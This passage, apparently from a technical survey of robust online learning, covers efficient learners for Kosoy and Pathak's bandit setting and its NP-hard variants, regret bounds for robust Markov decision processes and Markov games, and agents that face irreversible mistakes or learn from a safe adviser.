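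The learner scores each outcome by its reward plus a penalty, which is larger the less the outcome resembles those seen so far. An arm's score is the lowest score among its outcomes. The penalty makes the learner optimistic because it treats unfamiliar bad outcomes as unlikely to be allowed. Finding the arm with the highest score means maximising over arms and minimising over outcomes, which Kosoy and Pathak turn into a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints. The problem isn't convex, but it has six constraints in any dimension, and Bienstock proved in 2016 that such problems can be solved approximately and efficiently.

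The learner solves this problem only once per block of plays and needs on the order of ln T blocks. Its √T rate is optimal up to logarithms, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. The factor multiplying √T can grow quadratically with the dimensions and like 1/S². Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with improving their earlier T^(2/3) rate to √T.

Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard. An efficient randomised learner would then give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

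| Arms | Outcomes | Hypotheses | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Equations with C independent of the arm | Yes |
| Short list | Any | Any | Yes, Exp3 |
| Ball | Simplex | Equations with C independent of the arm | No, if NP-hard problems are intractable |
| Cube or other polytope | Ball | Equations with C independent of the arm | No, on the same condition |
| Ball | Ball | Equations with C dependent on the arm | No, on the same condition |

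The simplex is a troubling case because it is the natural way to describe the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes. The proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Kosoy and Pathak construct a bandit in which the best arm's maximin value is proportional to the square root of this maximum number of links, so a method for finding a nearly optimal arm could also be used to solve MAX-CUT.

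In all three intractable cases in the table, the hard part is planning, which means finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known. Learning can't be easier than planning, because a planner could simulate nature's worst responses, let the learner play against them, and pick at random one of the arms the learner played. If the learner has low regret, that arm is probably close to the best.

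Easy planning doesn't guarantee easy learning either. In another construction, each hypothesis specifies a secret group of k nodes in a network, and the best arm is that group, so planning only requires reading it off. But nature can respond to every play by showing the same network, which may contain several groups of k nodes whose members are all linked to each other. Any of these could be the secret group, and an arm earns the full reward only if it is one of them. An agent with low regret would therefore have to find such a group, which is NP-hard in general.

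These results limit both IUCB and E2D. Once IUCB's confidence set contains only one hypothesis, finding the best arm is the planning problem, which is NP-hard in some cases within Kosoy's setting. So no implementation of IUCB can be efficient across the whole setting unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. E2D requires the maximin value of every remaining hypothesis, so the same obstacle applies when there are too many arms to list.

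Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether their techniques can make learning efficient in the broader setting of Appel and Kosoy, which also includes tasks with many steps. A designer could try to convert a problem to the tractable case by enclosing a simplex of outcomes in a ball, but the agent would then have to guard against expected outcomes that can't occur. This may lower the maximin value and weaken the guarantee.

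## Tasks with many steps: robust Markov decision processes

In a bandit problem, playing an arm affects the current reward and what the agent learns. In many tasks, an action also affects the situation the agent faces next. A Markov decision process describes such a task with a list of states. At each step, the agent sees the current state, takes an action and receives a reward. The state and action together determine a probability distribution over the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, they determine only a set of distributions, and nature may pick any of them.

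Most of the research divides the task into fixed-length episodes, and the agent starts afresh after each one. In the regret bounds below, T is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, S the number of states and A the number of actions available in each state.

### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose a machine either works or is broken, and an episode has three steps. A working machine yields a reward of 1 per step, and a broken one yields nothing. Under normal conditions, a working machine never breaks, and the agent can try to repair a broken one with arm A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or arm B, with probability 0.7. The actual probabilities may differ from these by up to 0.1, so a working machine may break with probability up to 0.1, and either repair may be up to 0.1 less likely to succeed.

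The agent finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step with the robust Bellman equation:

value of a state = highest, over all actions, of (reward + lower expectation of the next state's value)

| Steps left | Working | Broken, agent uses arm A | Broken, agent uses arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 1.12 | 1.38 |

With two steps left, a working machine yields 1 now and still works in the last step with probability at least 0.9, so its worst-case value is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. With three steps left, its worst-case value is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 2.77, compared with 3 if it were certain to keep working.

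The calculation assumes that nature can choose probabilities separately for every state, action and step. A set of probabilities that allows this is called rectangular. If a single hidden fault fixed all the probabilities for the whole episode, a rectangular set would still let nature combine the worst parts of different faults, so the computed values might be too low. Epstein and Schneider's agent has the same drawback because it also assumes the worst at each step separately.

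### Where the data come from

Three learning problems go by the name of robust reinforcement learning:

- The agent has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. It must then do well in environments that differ somewhat from the simulator.
- The agent must do well in such environments too, but it can only act in a training environment, so it sees only the states it reaches there. The designer knows how far reality may deviate from training, but nobody knows the training probabilities themselves.
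- There is no separate training environment. Nature is already choosing from the sets while the agent learns, and the agent doesn't know the sets.

With a simulator, exploration is easy. If the agent doesn't know whether arm B repairs the machine with probability 0.3 or 0.7, it can ask for 84 simulated repairs and will pick the wrong arm with a probability of only about 0.01 per cent. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, give the best known rate for sets like the one above, where nature can shift a probability of up to ρ. Up to logarithms, the number of samples needed is of order

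min(H, 1/ρ) × H² × S × A / (permitted error)²

The result applies to tasks that discount later rewards, and H is their effective length. More ambiguity makes the problem easier. Nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ from anywhere, so the agent's current state matters less, and no state's value exceeds the worst state's by more than 1/ρ. With H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the agent needs about a tenth of the samples it would need without ambiguity.

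### States that training never reaches

The agent is much worse off if it can only act in the training environment. In the machine example, the training machine never breaks, so the agent earns the full 3 in every episode and never gets to try either repair. But in the worst case, the real machine breaks with probability 0.1, and the agent then has to choose between a repair that works with probability 0.4 and one that works with probability 0.6 or 0.2.

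In this problem, the regret for each episode is the highest worst-case value of any policy minus the worst-case value of the policy the agent used. Choosing the wrong repair with two steps left lowers the value by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The agent has no evidence about B, so however long it trains, it can do no better than toss a coin, for a regret of 0.01 per episode, or 100 over 10,000 episodes.

Lu and colleagues used a two-state example of this kind to prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order ρHT on some task. They attribute this to support shift, meaning that the worst case gives positive probability to states that have zero probability in training. Giving those states a tiny probability in training does not solve the problem. If the training machine broke with probability 2^(−H), the agent would still need exponentially many episodes to learn how to repair it. Lu and colleagues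 also found errors in an earlier proof that claimed regret of order √T for a problem of this kind, as did *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

Some extra assumption is therefore necessary. Lu and colleagues propose assuming that the worst state has a value of exactly 0. This is true, for example, if a broken machine stays broken until the end of the episode. The worst case is then that the machine breaks, but the agent has no decision to make afterwards, so it doesn't matter that it has never seen a broken machine. The value at the start is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, whatever the agent knows about repairs.

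The assumption also limits how much nature can gain by changing the probabilities of the other states. In each step, nature can make a state at most 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as in training. These factors multiply over an episode, but in each step the agent also has only a 1 − ρ chance of avoiding the worthless state, and the two effects cancel. Lu and colleagues apply the result to a shop that orders stock under uncertain demand. If the backlog of unfilled orders grows too large, the shop enters an emergency state that it can't leave, like the machine that stays broken.

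### Adding a bonus to the worst case

The algorithm of Lu and colleagues, OPROVI-TV, combines the robust Bellman equation with a confidence bonus. In every episode, the agent does the following:

1. Estimate the training probabilities from the share of times each next state has followed each state and action.
2. Working backwards from the last step, compute for every state and action the reward, plus the lower expectation of the next state's optimistic value over the set around the estimate, plus a bonus. Cap the result at min(H, 1/ρ).
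3. In each state, take the action with the highest result, and add the episode's transitions to the data.

The agent is thus optimistic about the training probabilities, which it can learn, and pessimistic about how nature will change them, which it can't. The bonus shrinks as the agent repeats an action in a state, as in UCB. With the assumption of a worthless state, regret is at most of order

√(min(H, 1/ρ) × H² × S × A × T)

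up to logarithms, and the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy has the same rate as the best simulator methods.

He et al. replaced the assumption about the worst state with the supremal visitation ratio, which measures how hard exploration is. It divides the probability of being in a state in the worst case by the probability in training, and takes the largest value over all policies, states and steps. If the machine breaks with probability 0.001 in training, it breaks with probability 0.101 in the worst case, so the ratio is 101. The agent then needs about 84,000 training episodes to try arm B 84 times with two steps left.

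Their algorithm, ORBIT, also adds a bonus to a robust Bellman equation. For sets like the one in the example, its regret is at most of order

H² × √(ratio × S³ × A × T)

and no algorithm can avoid the square root of the ratio. A ratio of 101 therefore multiplies the regret by about ten. In their hardest examples, the ratio grows exponentially with the number of actions. The bonus is very cautious. For the machine, with 10,000 episodes and a 1 per cent error rate, it stays above 3, the largest possible total reward, until the agent has tried an action about 930 times in the same state and step.

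In one simulation, an ordinary algorithm's performance fell sharply as the test environment became less like the training environment. Once the measured difference exceeded 0.6, all the robust policies did better than the ordinary algorithm. In Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent has to cross ice without falling into holes, the robust policies did better in most cases.

ORBIT also covers sets that measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared divergence. Such sets exclude any transition that is impossible in training. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, argue that rarely visited states are then no longer a problem. For chi-squared sets of radius σ, they give a sample bound of order

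H⁵ × (1 + σ) × S × A / (permitted error)²

with no condition on visits. But a simple example casts doubt on this bound. Suppose each step of a long corridor leads either further in or out to a safe, rewarding state, each with probability 0.5 in training. The chi-squared divergence between this distribution and certainly going further in is exactly 1. So with σ = 1, nature can force the agent all the way to the end of the corridor. If the corridor has 40 steps and the agent faces an important choice at the end, it will get there in training about once in a trillion episodes. The bound grows only like a power of the corridor's length, while the number of episodes needed doubles with every step. The visitation ratio does capture this difficulty, since it is 2⁴⁰ here. For Kullback–Leibler sets, the bound that Ghosh and colleagues give grows exponentially with H², so the example doesn't contradict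 it.

### Hindsight regret over long episodes

When nature chooses from the sets while the agent is learning, the agent experiences the bad cases itself, so missing training data are no longer the main obstacle. But the agent needs a benchmark it can reach. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, showed that the best policy in hindsight is too demanding a benchmark. In their setting, an opponent also acts in every step, and the agent sees its reward and the next state but not the opponent's action, which corresponds to nature's choice from the set.

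Their proof uses a combination lock. To earn a high reward at the end of the episode, the agent has to take the right one of two actions in every step, according to a secret code of H bits. The opponent randomises the states that the agent passes through, so they look the same whether or not the last action was right. Only the final reward carries information. The agent in effect faces a bandit with 2^H arms, and its hindsight regret is at least of order

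min(√(2^H × T), T)

With 30 steps, regret can grow in proportion to T for about a billion episodes, even with at most two states per step and two actions per state. The maximin benchmark allows for the possibility that the opponent could also have changed the code in every episode, in which case nobody could do better than guess.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives an even simpler example. There is one state, the opponent chooses 0 or 1 at random in every step, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it matches the opponent's last choice. Every policy has an expected reward of 0.5 per episode. But a policy chosen in hindsight can use the opponent's earlier choices in each episode to predict the last one. Such a policy would have earned at least 0.75 per episode. After T episodes of H steps, the agent's regret is therefore at least T/4 until T reaches 2^(H−2), which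 is about 270 million for 30 steps. The agent has made no mistake that it could learn from, because the policy chosen in hindsight only fits the opponent's random choices.

### Learning the sets themselves

With the maximin value as the benchmark, Tian and colleagues found an efficient algorithm. Their agent can't learn the transition probabilities, because they depend on what the opponent does, and it doesn't try to. It runs a small adversarial bandit algorithm in every state and step. The payoff for an action is the reward plus the current estimate of the next state's value, and a bonus keeps the estimates optimistic. The regret is at most of order

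H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3)

up to logarithms, however many actions the opponent has.

Appel and Kosoy improved the dependence on T by treating each episode as one round of a bandit, so that the agent can use E2D. The arm is the policy the agent follows during the episode, and the outcome is everything it observes. A hypothesis assigns to each policy the set of all outcome distributions that nature could produce by choosing from the transition sets. There are too many policies to list (more than 10²³ deterministic ones with five states, three actions and ten steps), but the regret bound of E2D depends on the coefficient and the estimation error, not directly on the number of arms.

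Estimating the transition sets is harder, because a convex set of distributions can have any shape and a finite list of numbers can't describe them all. Appel and Kosoy replace each hypothesis with a simpler one that makes a claim about only one recommended action in each state and step. The claim is an inequality like those in the floor reading:

expected value of (reward + a number assigned to the next state) ≥ a constant

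For a broken machine with two steps left, the claim might be that arm B leads to an expected value of at least 0.6. The simpler hypothesis is true whenever the original is, and low regret against the simpler hypothesis implies low regret against the original.

Each claim needs about S numbers, and there are HS claims, so the estimation error β is of order HS², up to logarithms. The coefficient is of order √(HSA) × ε, where ε² = β/T. Multiplying by T gives

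regret of order H × √(S³ × A × T)

Appel and Kosoy's bound assumes that nature can always keep the expected reward for the rest of an episode at or below 1. Tian and colleagues don't assume this, which accounts for one of the two factors of H in their bound. If we adjust for that and ignore logarithms and constants, Appel and Kosoy's bound is smaller only when T is above S⁷ × A, which is 20 million episodes with ten states and two actions.

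The method is also far too slow to run on large tasks. Appel and Kosoy asked whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order √T. One exists for agents that see the opponent's actions, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural when the opponent stands for everything the agent can't model.

### What has changed since 2025

The question is still open for agents that can't see the opponent's actions, according to Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. Their own algorithm has regret of order

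H^(3/2) × S × √(A × T)

where S counts the same state in different steps separately, but it takes exponential time. It keeps a list of candidate tables, each of which predicts the future loss from every state. With six states, three steps and 10,000 episodes, the list may contain up to 7 × 10²⁶ tables.

Liu and colleagues' bound isn't directly comparable with Appel and Kosoy's. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, nature sees the action the agent has drawn. Liu and colleagues let the opponent see the agent's policy but not the action drawn from it. The agent can therefore hedge by randomising, and they compare its performance with a correspondingly higher benchmark.

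They also measure regret against the empirical Nash value, a benchmark introduced in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026). It is the highest value a policy can guarantee when the opponent is restricted to the mixtures of actions it actually used in each state and step. If arm B gives a reward of 0.6 in every round, H1 guarantees the agent only 0.5, but the empirical Nash value is 0.6. When the opponent never changes its policy, this benchmark is the same as the one used for ordinary regret. The algorithm in the earlier paper has regret of order √T against such an opponent and T^(2/3) in the worst case.

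Liu and colleagues explain why methods that learn separately in each state tend not to do better than T^(2/3). Suppose that over a million episodes, the second step causes no loss in the first 990,000 and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. An agent that estimates this loss by its running average puts it at only 0.01 after the last episode. Over the bad period, the estimates add up to about 50, while the real loss is 10,000. The learner at the first step therefore gets badly misleading information about where its actions lead.

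If the agent restarts its averages more often, it notices the change sooner but discards data it needs to tell similar actions apart. Restarting every W episodes adds regret of order W from reacting slowly and T/√W from relearning, and the best compromise is again T^(2/3). The new algorithm avoids this conflict. It judges each table of predictions on whole episodes, then chooses in each state how much to rely on each table so that the predictions for successive steps stay consistent.

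### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

All of these bounds rely on each episode starting afresh. A machine that stays broken until the end of an episode makes learning easier, because the agent gets a new machine in the next episode. If the agent has only one machine, permanent breakage can make low regret impossible.

Suppose arm A pays 0.5 per round for certain. Arm B either pays 0.7 per round or destroys the agent's equipment, after which it earns nothing for ever. The agent has no way to tell which except to try B. Until it does, it sees the same rewards in both cases, so the average time at which it first tries B is the same in both. Let m be that time as a share of the horizon, with m = 1 if it never tries B. Then

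- regret if B is good is at least 0.2 × m × T
- regret if B is fatal is at least about 0.5 × (1 − m) × T

The larger of the two is smallest at m = 5/7, where both are T/7, or about 1,430 over 10,000 rounds. So even with better updating or a more careful exploration schedule, the agent's regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of the two cases. This argument already works with two precise hypotheses, and adding sets of distributions only widens the range of possible environments.

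General guarantees therefore need a condition that rules out fatal mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that considers a countable list of precise environments, in which the next observation may depend on the entire history. The agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a long time, and then draws again. They proved that the expected gap between the agent's future discounted reward and the best still achievable shrinks to zero.

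Because the agent is judged against the best value still achievable, one that has destroyed its equipment and can't do better than zero counts as optimal from then on. To bound regret, Leike and colleagues add a recoverability condition. For any policy, the expected difference between the best future value available after following it up to time t and the best available after following the optimal policy up to time t must shrink to zero as t increases. Given this condition and some conditions on the discounting, regret grows more slowly than T.

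The fatal arm violates the condition, because the best future reward is 0 per round after trying it and 0.5 otherwise. The repairable machine satisfies it, because even if nature always makes the worst choice, arm A repairs the machine with probability 0.4 per step, which takes 2.5 steps on average. But the theorem assumes a single prior over precise environments, so it doesn't cover an agent that has a set of priors or faces a nature that keeps choosing from a set.

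### Safe policies and advisers

If the designer can't rule out fatal mistakes, the agent needs knowledge from outside its own trials. The designer may know one safe policy, such as always playing A. The agent can then restrict its experiments to actions after which it can return to that policy under every hypothesis in its confidence set. If the hypotheses are set-valued, it has to use the lowest probability of return that each one allows. This prevents disasters as long as the true hypothesis stays in the confidence set, but it doesn't guarantee low regret. In the example, B is fatal under one of the hypotheses, so the agent never tries B and loses 2,000 if B is good.

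In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) lets the agent hand over some of its decisions to an adviser who never makes a fatal mistake and takes an optimal action with at least some minimum probability. The agent learns from the adviser's choices which actions are safe. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this setting that doesn't require episodes or a trap-free environment, but it covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

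Suppose the adviser plays B at least 10 per cent of the time if B is good and never if it is fatal. The agent lets the adviser decide until the adviser plays B or 88 rounds have passed. If B is good, the adviser plays it after about ten rounds on average, and the agent then switches to B, having lost about 2. The chance that a good B goes unplayed for all 88 rounds is about 1 in 10,000, which adds 0.2 to the expected regret. If B is fatal, the agent stays with A and loses nothing.

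The adviser reduces the worst-case regret from about 1,430 to about 2, not counting the adviser's time. But the designer now has to trust the adviser. If the adviser avoids B out of habit, the agent will wrongly conclude that B is fatal. If the adviser doesn't know about the danger either, the agent may follow the adviser into it.
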